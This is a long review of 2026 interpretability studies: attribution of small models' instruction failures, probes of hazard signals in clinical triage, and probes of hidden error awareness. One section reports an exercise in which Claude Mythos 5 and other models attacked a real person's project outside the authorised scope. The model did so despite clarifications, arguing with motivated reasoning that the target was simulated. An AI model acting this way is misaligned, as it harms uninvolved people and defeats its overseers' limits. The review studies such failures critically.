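The rule makes comparisons clean, but it skews the sample towards mistakes that one different word would have fixed, because it leaves out failures in which the model could not have continued correctly even with that change. The 1-point threshold also removes near ties, where contrary evidence may have come closest to changing the output. The sample size is uncertain too, because the percentages imply about 145 usable cases on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but the paper's appendix gives a total of 57 for those tests.

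### Mostly too little weight on the right words

Two annotators labelled each failure using the word scores, and also the graphs when the scores didn't help. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four tests. Of 20 IFEval cases, 70% showed only that pattern, 5% showed only too much weight on irrelevant words, and 25% showed both.

In one programming example, Qwen3-0.6B gave too much weight to a token in the prompt. The task was to list the even digits between two numbers given in either order, so the loop should have started from the smaller one. The model started it from `a`, the first number given. An earlier "(a" token in the prompt had high relevance for that choice but contributed much less in Qwen3-8B.

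The label "too little weight" doesn't show that small models mostly break instructions because the instructions barely register. Almost any instruction that was outweighed could get this label once the model has broken it. For example, an instruction with a relevance of −5 that needed −9 to prevail had too little weight, but it was also outweighed. A count of how many contrary instructions had clearly negative relevance, and how many had none, would be better evidence of whether the models had registered them.

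The labels also depend on judgement. Before the annotators discussed the categories, they agreed on the failure pattern in 39% of IFEval cases, 40% of MATH cases and 58% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 83%, but Tan and colleagues don't report a later figure for IFEval or MATH.

A masking test gives firmer evidence that AttnLRP can find the words that support an error. In 60 failures from all four tests, the researchers masked the words with the highest relevance, one after another, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. AttnLRP needed 1.7 words on average and worked every time. CP-LRP needed 2.0 words, and a ranking by gradient size needed 3.7 and failed in 3.3% of cases. But the test counts any move away from the wrong token as a success, even a move to another wrong one. It also doesn't mask the words with negative relevance, so it doesn't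 show that these words actually counted against the error.

### Errors with no opposing word to find

Word scores did not help explain the error in 23 of the 57 cases in the appendix. Results were worst in mathematics, where many failures remained unexplained even after the researchers had built graphs. In one of them, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20. After writing 1.4, it wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. No word in the prompt gives the correct digit, so support for it would have to come from a calculation inside the layers. A method that divides the gap among words cannot show that calculation. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons, which they did not attempt.

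In the graph for another mathematics case, most of the support for the wrong token came from the model's built-in biases, especially from the marker that opens every input. The written reasoning contributed very little. The paper describes this as bias suppressing the evidence, but the low score for the reasoning fits unused evidence at least as well. Attention heads often attend to the opening marker when no other token is useful, so it tends to receive a large relevance score, and Tan and colleagues exclude it when they scale the scores for display. A map of word scores can therefore seem to show two phrases competing when the largest contribution came from a marker with no content.

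### Larger models and longer training

The comma case suggests that larger models register instructions that smaller ones miss. To check this, Tan and colleagues replayed Qwen3-0.6B's IFEval failures through models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most cases, the larger models no longer preferred the wrong token. The average relevance of the instruction words was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the larger ones. Where the larger models still preferred the wrong token, the relevances had hardly changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the improvement with scale is real and doesn't just come from exploiting accidental cues.

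That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours it. The cases were chosen because the smallest model had failed on them, so almost any other competent model would do better, whatever its size. Some of the shift also follows from arithmetic, because relevances add up roughly to Δℓ, so some words have to become more negative when Δℓ falls below zero. The result is still useful because the instruction was among the words that did, when the whole change could have come from the others. Replaying the larger models' failures through the smallest one would be a fairer test.

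The team followed a second set of failures through the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model, choosing cases it got wrong after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on example answers. The wrong tokens' leads shrank steadily at later stages. The sharpest early change, between steps 1,000 and 2,000, came mainly from the words of the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's relevance fell more gradually. These cases have the same selection problem, because they too were chosen from the model's failures at its weakest.

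### What a relevance score depends on

These scores all depend on the choice of the better token. In the tonic case, the user had asked for the keyword "brand" followed by a name in brackets, so a good answer might have begun with "brand" instead of "<<". With "brand" as the alternative, the word "brand" might have had more negative relevance and the words about brackets less. Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs of tokens in each of 12 cases and found that, on average, 7.5 of the ten most positively relevant words stayed the same. They don't report how much the negative words changed, which one would need to know to trust a claim about contrary evidence.

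The shares also don't add up exactly to the gap. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that normalisation and attention depend on the input, which breaks the balance between the relevance entering and leaving a layer. CP-LRP preserves the balance by treating attention as fixed. AttnLRP follows relevance through the attention calculation and loses some of it. Arras and colleagues defend this loss, arguing that the calculation can produce a non-zero output from all-zero inputs, so part of the output belongs to no input. Still, a relevance of −5 can't be read as exactly 5 points taken off the wrong token's lead.

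A relevance score also doesn't reliably predict what would happen if someone removed the word. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, AttnLRP's equal splitting gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0.

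You et al. then tested BERT, an older language model, on film reviews. The correlation between a word's AttnLRP score and the effect of removing it was only 0.22 on one collection and 0.25 on another, compared with 0.52 and 0.26 for CP-LRP. On the collection where the two methods differed most, AttnLRP was better at finding the words whose removal did the most damage, but worse at the bottom of the ranking, which should contain the words that count against the output. These results may not carry over to Qwen3, because BERT was classifying reviews rather than generating text, but they are a reason to trust AttnLRP more when it identifies words that support an output than when it identifies words that count against it.

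The sign of a score is weak evidence by itself. Arras and colleagues scored how relevant each word in real sentences was to a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, which should depend on the verb's subject. They checked how often the subject had positive relevance and the other words had zero or negative relevance. AttnLRP scores fitted that pattern for only 33% to 41% of tokens, depending on the model, while random scores fitted it for 50%. Negative relevance on "brackets" is therefore more convincing if it is much larger in magnitude than the relevance of words that have no bearing on the choice.

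A newer method avoids some of these problems by measuring a change that really occurs. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run a model on the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen words masked. They then divide the change in the response's log-probability among those words. Ordinary gradients use the slope at one point. DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two runs,

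slope = (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

where a is the input to an operation, h is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the original and the masked run. The word scores therefore add up to the measured change. On Qwen3-8B, deleting words in the order DeltaTrace ranked them lowered the response's score faster than AttnLRP's order did on 12 of 13 tasks. The method explains a whole response, however, and doesn't compare it with a better one. A negative score means that a word made the response less likely, without indicating what the word favoured instead.

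### When the model's own words are part of the input

When Qwen3-0.6B wrote the forbidden comma, its input already included seven words it had written. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores in such a case have no fixed meaning until someone specifies which words can receive credit and what stays fixed. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", for example, there are two correct ways to assign credit for "noir", and they answer different questions. Much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely, if every earlier word can receive it, but most goes to "black" if only the prompt can.

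Nguyen measured the difference on 120 short factual questions. When all words were eligible, the model's own words received 29% of the total score and the question received 25%. Holding the model's words fixed and scoring only the prompt also reordered the prompt words, and only a little over half of the top five stayed the same. Scoring a token's log-probability instead of its logit reordered them too, but this doesn't affect Δℓ, because the term that turns logits into log-probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the proportions may differ for relevance propagation and for longer replies.

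Tan and colleagues let every earlier word receive credit, including words the model wrote itself. They report separate scores for the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far. This prevents the most basic misreading, that a high score for the model's own words means the prompt didn't matter. But they don't trace the credit given to those words back to whatever made the model write them. For example, the request for a Shakespearean style probably helped produce "thy golden halls". If that phrase then made a comma more likely, the phrase gets credit for that effect, but the request doesn't.

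This also complicates the tonic case. Because the model had just repeated the request, "brackets" and "<<" appeared in both the user's message and the model's copy. If most of the negative relevance fell on the copy, the opposition to "First" may have come largely from the model's own recent text, and the user's instruction may have mattered mainly as something to copy. Masking those words only in the user's message, then only in the copy, would show how much of the opposition came from each.

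## Hazards a model recognised but did not act on

Word scores work best when the evidence against an error is in a particular phrase, such as a ban on commas, but a medical hazard is often spread over a whole message. A patient who mentions having kidney disease and taking ibuprofen every day may be in danger, though neither fact is alarming alone. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports using a probe on a model that read patients' messages. The probe found a signal inside the model for nearly all the hazards, but the model flagged fewer than half, and attempts to make it flag the rest mostly failed.

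### The messages and the scoring

The study used 400 cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those contained a hazard, ranging from anaphylaxis and drug interactions to privacy problems. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of those contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

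The model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers. Its prompt described it as a triage assistant helping a care coordinator, with instructions to recommend an action if it saw a hazard and to reassure if it didn't. A program searched its free-text replies for phrases such as "call 911", "emergency room", "call your doctor" and "same day", and counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained one. By this measure the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases.

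The list of phrases was too narrow. It omitted "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of a recommendation, and "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is a natural thing to tell a care coordinator. When Basu and colleagues refined the program, detections rose to 105, or 72.9%. About half of the apparent misses therefore seem to have been warnings phrased in ways the original list didn't cover.

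### What the probe could read

To build the probe, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of the input and trained a classifier to predict the physicians' label:

P(hazard) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the averaged vector, w and b are learned from labelled cases, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier was trained on four-fifths of the cases and tested on the remaining fifth, with a different fifth held out each time until every case had been tested. It did best at layer 23, with an AUROC of 98.2%.

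Most of the hazards were physician-written and most of the benign cases were real messages, so a classifier could get 80% of the cases right without recognising danger, by labelling every physician-written case hazardous and every real message benign. The probe at layer 23 reached 96.25%, with 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 errors were on physician-written cases, the probe classified 92.5% of those cases correctly, compared with 66% for always guessing "hazard". On the real messages, however, it could have missed all 12 hazards and still reached the same overall accuracy.

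The probe also scored 96.4% at the earliest layer, where an averaged vector reflects little more than which words the message contains. The hazardous cases may have had a distinctive vocabulary. As a control, training the same classifier on word counts would show how much of the score came from vocabulary.

### Why the 53-point gap compares unlike quantities

Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and report a 53-point gap between the information the model encodes and its output. But the 98.2% is an AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks cases across all possible alarm thresholds, while the 45.1% is a detection rate at one threshold.

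Suppose a detector gives four hazards scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and four benign cases scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Every hazard scores higher than every benign case, so the AUROC is 100%. If the detector raises an alarm only above 0.5, it catches two of the four hazards, or 50%. The same subtraction would then give a 50-point gap, even though both figures come from the same detector. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would close the gap without changing any of the scores.

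A fair comparison would measure the probe's and the model's detection rates at the same false alarm rate. The model wrongly flagged about 16% of benign cases, so the researchers could set the probe's threshold to flag the same share and count the hazards each caught. Alternatively, they could ask the model whether the message contains a hazard, use the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" as its score, and compute an AUROC from those scores.

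The probe's published accuracy allows a rough version of the first comparison. The probe made 15 errors in total, so it must have caught at least 129 of the 144 hazards (89.6%) and raised at most 15 false alarms. The model caught 45.1% and raised 40 false alarms. The gap is therefore at least 44 points under the original scoring, but this minimum falls to about 17 points when the refined program scores the replies. The probe learned from hundreds of labelled cases what these physicians counted as a hazard, including privacy concerns and failures to take prescribed medicine, while the model had only a short prompt, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

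### Attempts to turn the signal into a warning

The researchers tried four kinds of intervention, one of them on a different model. The table gives the main results, and the last two rows each show the result at the best strength tested.

| Intervention | Model | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set hazard concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
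| Raise hazard features at layer 14 | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Add a "detected" direction at layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Add a "detected" direction at layer 23 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, routes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can turn up or down. For each case, the researchers chose 20 concepts associated with the hazard. Turning them off corrected more misses than turning them up, the opposite of what one would expect if they carried the hazard signal, and random concepts did about as well. Almost all the concepts were inactive, with 99.92% of activations below 0.01. The result suggests that this model's hazard signal mostly bypassed the labelled concepts, but it is not evidence of how Qwen used its own signal.

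For Qwen, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the 400 cases and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They raised the top 20 to the level typical of detected hazards, then to twice that level. Neither change made Qwen detect a hazard it had missed or miss one it had detected. They suggest that later layers compensated. But changing random features had no effect either. The procedure also replaces the model's vector at layer 14 with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which should have disturbed at least a few replies. Checking whether the logits moved could rule out a fault in the intervention.

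The researchers also applied the logit lens and found that words such as "911" and "emergency" never ranked near the top, even for hazards the model detected. This is limited evidence because they read only the position just before the reply began, and a reply can give a warning without opening with "911".

The last two rows of the table are both steering, although the paper calls one activation patching and the other a truthfulness separator vector. The direction d was the average vector for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1, and the researchers added it at a strength α:

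h′ = h + αd

At a strength of 1, each version lost as many detections as it gained, and so did a random direction. The best result came at a strength of 10, where the layer-23 version corrected 24% of misses and lost 6% of detections. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. At a strength of 5, a random direction corrected 3 misses and lost 9 detections, while the layer-23 direction gained a net 10 detections, so the choice of direction probably mattered. The comparison doesn't count new false alarms on the 256 benign cases, which pushing a model towards warnings could easily produce.

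### What the failed corrections mean

A failed correction is weak evidence that the model didn't use the signal. One could test whether it did by removing the hazard signal from cases Qwen had flagged and checking whether its warnings became less likely. None of the Qwen experiments did this.

The direction Basu and colleagues added separated detected hazards from missed ones, so it didn't strengthen the signal the probe had found. Its cosine similarity with the direction separating hazardous cases from benign ones was only 0.50, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. They had also used the narrow list of phrases to decide which hazards counted as missed, so the added direction may have partly captured a difference in wording, such as "call your doctor" versus "contact the patient's healthcare provider". They argue that the list affected steered and unsteered replies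 equally and so didn't bias the comparison. But the list also shaped the direction, and because of it, about half of the replies they were trying to correct probably needed no correction.

The probe gives reasonable evidence that Qwen registered something related to danger in the physician-written cases. For the 39 hazards that Qwen still missed under the refined scoring, this signal could have been unused or outweighed. Counting phrases would not detect a signal that made a warning more likely, but not likely enough to appear.

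In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge work on model internals by the decisions it makes possible. This is a general reply to pessimism about such methods, and they do not discuss the clinical study. They concede that prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better than interpretability methods, and want researchers to include both as baselines. Basu and colleagues tested a prompt with an added safety reminder on Steerling-8B, but left it out of their main comparison. They report no such test on Qwen, so it is unclear whether Qwen's errors were hard to correct or these particular methods were poor.

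Orgad and colleagues also point out that people can act on an internal signal without changing the model's answer. A hospital could use the signal to decide which messages a clinician should read. Basu and colleagues suggest the same use for their probe. This use looks more promising than steering because the signal only has to predict hazards, whether or not the model uses it. Twelve real hazards are too few to show how well this would work.

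### A target the model could identify as a real person

The clinical study examined the model's internal state but measured its behaviour crudely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied a case in which the behaviour is clear but nobody has published a reading of the internal state. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 during which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the exercise. The attempt caused no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

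During the incident, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. On long tasks, the model periodically replaces its history with a written summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications, some stating that the maintainer was a real person or was not an authorised target. They then gave the model the edited summary and either let it resume the task, with another AI model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it a direct question about the maintainer.

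When given about four of the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

The clarifications may have influenced the model even though the attack rate didn't change. If a model attacks in every run, the rate can't show whether new evidence made each attack slightly less likely. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo its earlier actions, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. So text in the summary could change what the model did, but the facts about the target didn't lower the attack rate by themselves.

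### Why a separate answer doesn't show what the run registered

Asking the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person changes the computation, because attention heads can use the words of the question to find the relevant clarifications and carry them to the answer. The prompt may not trigger that retrieval when the model is choosing its next action. The separate answer therefore shows that the model can draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but not that it had done so when it attacked.

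The answers also depended on what the researchers asked and when. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether an attack would harm a real person, the mismatch between answer and behaviour was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn. It called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on, although another model judged that the new evidence pointed against any link to the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only 1. An answer collected at the start could misrepresent the model's state a few turns later.

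The model's reasoning during the attack is more direct evidence. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so in those runs the model had at least registered the possibility. Runs without such reasoning are harder to interpret, because a model can represent a concern without writing it down.

When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, it often relied on evidence that fitted a real person equally well. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably towards completing the task. That fits the pattern, but the maintainer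 was in fact real, so bad arguments for that conclusion would have been harder to notice.

Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from the models' own reasoning and answers, which they can't readily verify. To find out whether a model registered the clarifications during the attack, researchers would need to examine its internal state just before it chose to continue, without adding a question. They could then remove any representation of the target as a real person and measure whether the attack became more likely at that step.

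## Checking whether a probe reads the model's own knowledge

Reading a model's internal state avoids the side effects of asking it an extra question, but a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 short sums right but only 5 of 50 long ones. A probe trained to predict its errors might learn only to recognise long sums. If one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, this probe would rank them correctly 81% of the time, score them equally 18% of the time and rank them the wrong way round 1% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90.

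The probe couldn't identify the five short sums the model had got wrong, and counting digits could match its score. An AUROC of 0.90 would therefore not be evidence that the model had registered its own mistakes. Several experiments from 2026 test whether explanations such as digit count account for the common claim that language models know more than they show.

### How far difficulty alone can go

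*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) measured this effect in 192,315 solutions to maths problems by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Bulut predicted whether each solution was right using only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported in papers on internal probes.

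The reason is that an AUROC mixes two kinds of comparison:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both solutions address the same problem. A predictor that uses only the problem gives both solutions the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. If a study collects only one solution per problem, λ is 0 and the overall AUROC comes entirely from comparing different problems, so it can't distinguish a model that has registered a mistake from one that has registered a hard problem.

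Bulut also reconstructed an earlier experiment in which a probe read a reasoning model's state after four tokens of its solution. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when solutions to different problems were compared. When attempts at the same problem were compared, using the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, it was 0.496, no better than guessing. A probe retrained to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. The internal state carried very little information about individual attempts, and most of it came from three problems.

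### Comparing the probe with the model's own scores

Even if a probe reads something about the particular answer, the model's output scores may reveal the same thing. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by ranking possible answers to factual questions with a probe, and then with several scores computed from the model's output probabilities. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any of the output scores does.

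The probe did better than the output scores in all three open models, with an average relative improvement of 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe had been trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, such as who wrote a book or married a person. The output scores had no such training, so part of the gap may reflect what the probe learned about these types of questions.

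*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) used a task in which the output score is a single number. Qwen3-0.6B had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe trained on 29 of 30 types of logical argument and tested on the remaining one, with each type held out in turn, had an AUROC of 0.964.

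The apparent hidden knowledge also showed up in the model's answer margin, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, which had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The logit of YES was always higher, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. As in the invented example of the four hazards, the ranking was good but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Fitting a higher cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by lowering the average margin to about zero while largely preserving the order of the cases.

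Most of what the probe found was therefore evidence that had been outweighed. Something about an invalid conclusion reduced the lead of YES, but the model's general tendency to answer YES was stronger. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076 in this model, but by only 0.010 and 0.008 in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Only this advantage required access to the model's internal state.

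Some of the signal also came from how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe still scored 0.817 when the model was given the conclusion without its premises. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the score without premises fell to 0.592, while the score with premises was 0.915. This second result is better evidence that the model had checked the conclusion against the premises.

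### Answers that give nothing away

The task allowed only a one-word answer because text that a model writes freely may reveal whether its answer is right, and a probe on the state after that text can pick up the same clues. Villuri and colleagues call the visible answer the output channel, and closing it means giving the answer a fixed form that can't carry such clues. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to everything, so its answers couldn't have helped the probe distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

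The researchers then used a grid-walking task to remove plausibility as a clue. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model is asked whether a proposed final position is correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of another walk with the same number of moves, so a classifier given only the proposed position scored 0.500. The model again answered YES every time.

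| Task for Qwen3-0.6B | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Grid walks of 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Grid walks of 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On short walks, the probe recovered information that barely showed in the margin. This is some of the clearest evidence in the study for knowledge that the model's answer scores don't reflect, although a score of 0.704 means the signal was often wrong or missing. On long walks, the probe found almost nothing, probably because the model had not computed the ant's final position. This shows that the probe couldn't solve the task by itself, even with 1,600 examples.

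When the models wrote the logical conclusions themselves, the probes no longer beat simpler predictors. Under strict grading of the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, covering its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is easy to see in the text. Keyword grading made the probe look better than it was, because the grades partly depended on the same surface features. Before the answer began, four measures of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, also predicted correctness better than every probe.

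These results show that a high probe score during free writing can't establish that the internal states held hidden knowledge, but the results don't rule out such knowledge.

### Borrowing another model's internal state

A text classifier may do worse than a probe simply because it is poor at interpreting text. A stricter comparison gives the same question to a different language model and trains a probe on that model's internal state to predict whether the target model will answer correctly. If this probe works as well as one trained on the target's own internal state, the comparison gives no evidence that the target has private knowledge of whether it is likely to succeed.

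Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, recording each model's state at the end of the question. Across the full question sets, the target's own state gave little or no consistent advantage. One likely reason is that the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so anything in Gemma's state that predicted Gemma's success would usually predict Llama's as well.

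The researchers therefore kept the probes they had trained on all the questions, but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For all three models and all three sets of factual questions, the target's own state predicted its success better than any other model's state did. It had no advantage on maths problems.

The differences were small. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the comparison, the target's own state led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and by 0.015 to 0.025 on HotpotQA. On a third factual set, Mintaka, the lead ranged from zero to 0.032 and was statistically significant for only one of the four models. Other models' states did slightly better for every target on MATH, a set of competition problems, and better at most depths on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

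The contrast between facts and maths makes sense because which facts a model has retained depends on its own training, while much of what makes a maths problem hard is visible in the problem. The advantage on factual questions also appeared only after the early layers, at the depth where one would expect a model to start retrieving facts.

However, testing on disagreements puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. A probe trained on Gemma's state to predict Llama's success may learn to rely on signs that Gemma will succeed, because Llama usually succeeds when Gemma does. Those signs are misleading on the disagreements, so Llama's own probe could do better partly for that reason. The result is good evidence that some of these models carry private information about their success, but weaker evidence of how much any one of them has.

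Information about whether a model will answer correctly is also different from knowledge of the answer. A model's state might indicate that it has failed to retrieve the name of a book's author, and a probe could use this to predict an error. The prediction wouldn't show that the name was available somewhere inside the model.

### An error signal in the first step

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 100 maths problems and their solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, an open model. The probe read the model's internal state at the first step of reasoning and predicted, with an AUROC of 0.787, whether the final answer would be wrong. A classifier that read the words of that step scored 0.590. Asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave an average of 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

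The researchers conclude that the model detects its errors early and conceals them. Their estimate of 0.787 is based on 89 solutions (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.840). The text classifier was also at a disadvantage because it saw only the first step, while the model's internal state at that point can carry information about the whole question. The gap of about 0.20 could therefore be partly or entirely due to the question's difficulty.

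Yuan and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong solutions had higher error scores on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations depending on the model. But as Bulut points out, this comparison used complete solutions, so the early signal has no such control. The probe's best score, 0.953 on 200 further problems, also came from complete solutions, where the probe could have picked up visible signs of failure. The paper reports no text classifier score to compare with the probe's.

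### What four failed repairs can establish

Yuan and colleagues next tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers. They first subtracted the signal along the probe's direction during generation, as in amnesic probing, but at an adjustable strength α. A strength of 1 removes the signal, and larger values reverse it. They also tried three other methods: generating up to 12 solutions and keeping the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong, asking the model to try again, and copying internal states from correct solutions into new attempts.

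| Attempted repair | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the error direction (α = 1) | 53% → 55% | 60% → 61% |
| Reverse it strongly (α = 8) | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Pick the best of 12 by probe | 62%, against 75% by majority vote | 70%, against 75% by majority vote |
| Ask for a second attempt | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Replace states with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
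| Blend the two states equally | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

The paper interprets these failures as evidence that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. That may be right, but most of the experiments can't test it, because choosing among finished solutions and asking for another attempt don't change the signal. These methods test only whether the signal is useful.

Copying states changes far more than the error signal. Two solutions to the same problem contain different words at the same position, so a state from one may be incompatible with the text of the other. The researchers could have separated this damage from any effect of the error signal by copying states from a second wrong solution. If accuracy had fallen just as far, the collapse would not have depended on whether the copied solution was correct. In a related test, which they count as a failure, subtracting the error direction raised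 the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The reported percentages fit a sample of only 15 problems, so this might be two extra correct answers.

Removing the direction is the most relevant test, and it barely changed accuracy. But losing a warning about a mistake shouldn't make a model calculate better. If the model used the signal, removing it would more likely change how often the model hedged, checked its work or started again, and Yuan and colleagues measured only accuracy. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on deception and similar traits in models, adds that failed steering weakens a causal claim about a feature but doesn't rule out the feature's usefulness for detection.

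Another experiment shows why the choice of outcome matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They found a direction in the model's activations that separated confident answers from unconfident ones, then added or subtracted it as the model answered. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they pushed hardest towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

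This is good evidence that an internal signal related to confidence can control what a model does without making its answers more accurate. But the signal may also partly represent the decision to abstain, because the researchers measured confidence as the lead of the best answer over the option to abstain.

### Probes against better readers of the text

Later studies compared probes with stronger text-only baselines. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs each token through the same layers four times. After 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated an answer, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text scored 0.770, slightly more than the probe. A classifier based on word counts scored only 0.641, and using it as the sole baseline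 would have suggested that the model's activations held a lot of information about correctness that was missing from the text.

On a second set of questions, token probabilities and basic facts about the question scored 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the internal state. The probe did distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, ranking the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, but the word-count classifier did so in 75%. Both seemed mostly to detect attempts that would settle on an answer too soon, so the signal was in the visible text as well as the internal state.

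Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found that a probe of the model's internal state slightly outperformed a classifier using eleven features of the text. On complete maths solutions by two Qwen3 models, the probe scored 0.81, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the classifier. They had decided beforehand that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe was using internal information, and neither lead was that large.

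The researchers also tested whether probes could find the step at which a solution became impossible to rescue. No single probe did better than a rule that picked a late step based only on the solution's length. Two probes applied to the same states, but trained differently, gave opposite rankings of two types of failure. One tended to score solutions ruined by a single step as more likely to be correct than solutions that another attempt from the same point could have saved, while the other scored them as less likely. A probe's output therefore depends partly on its training and can't be taken as the model's own assessment.

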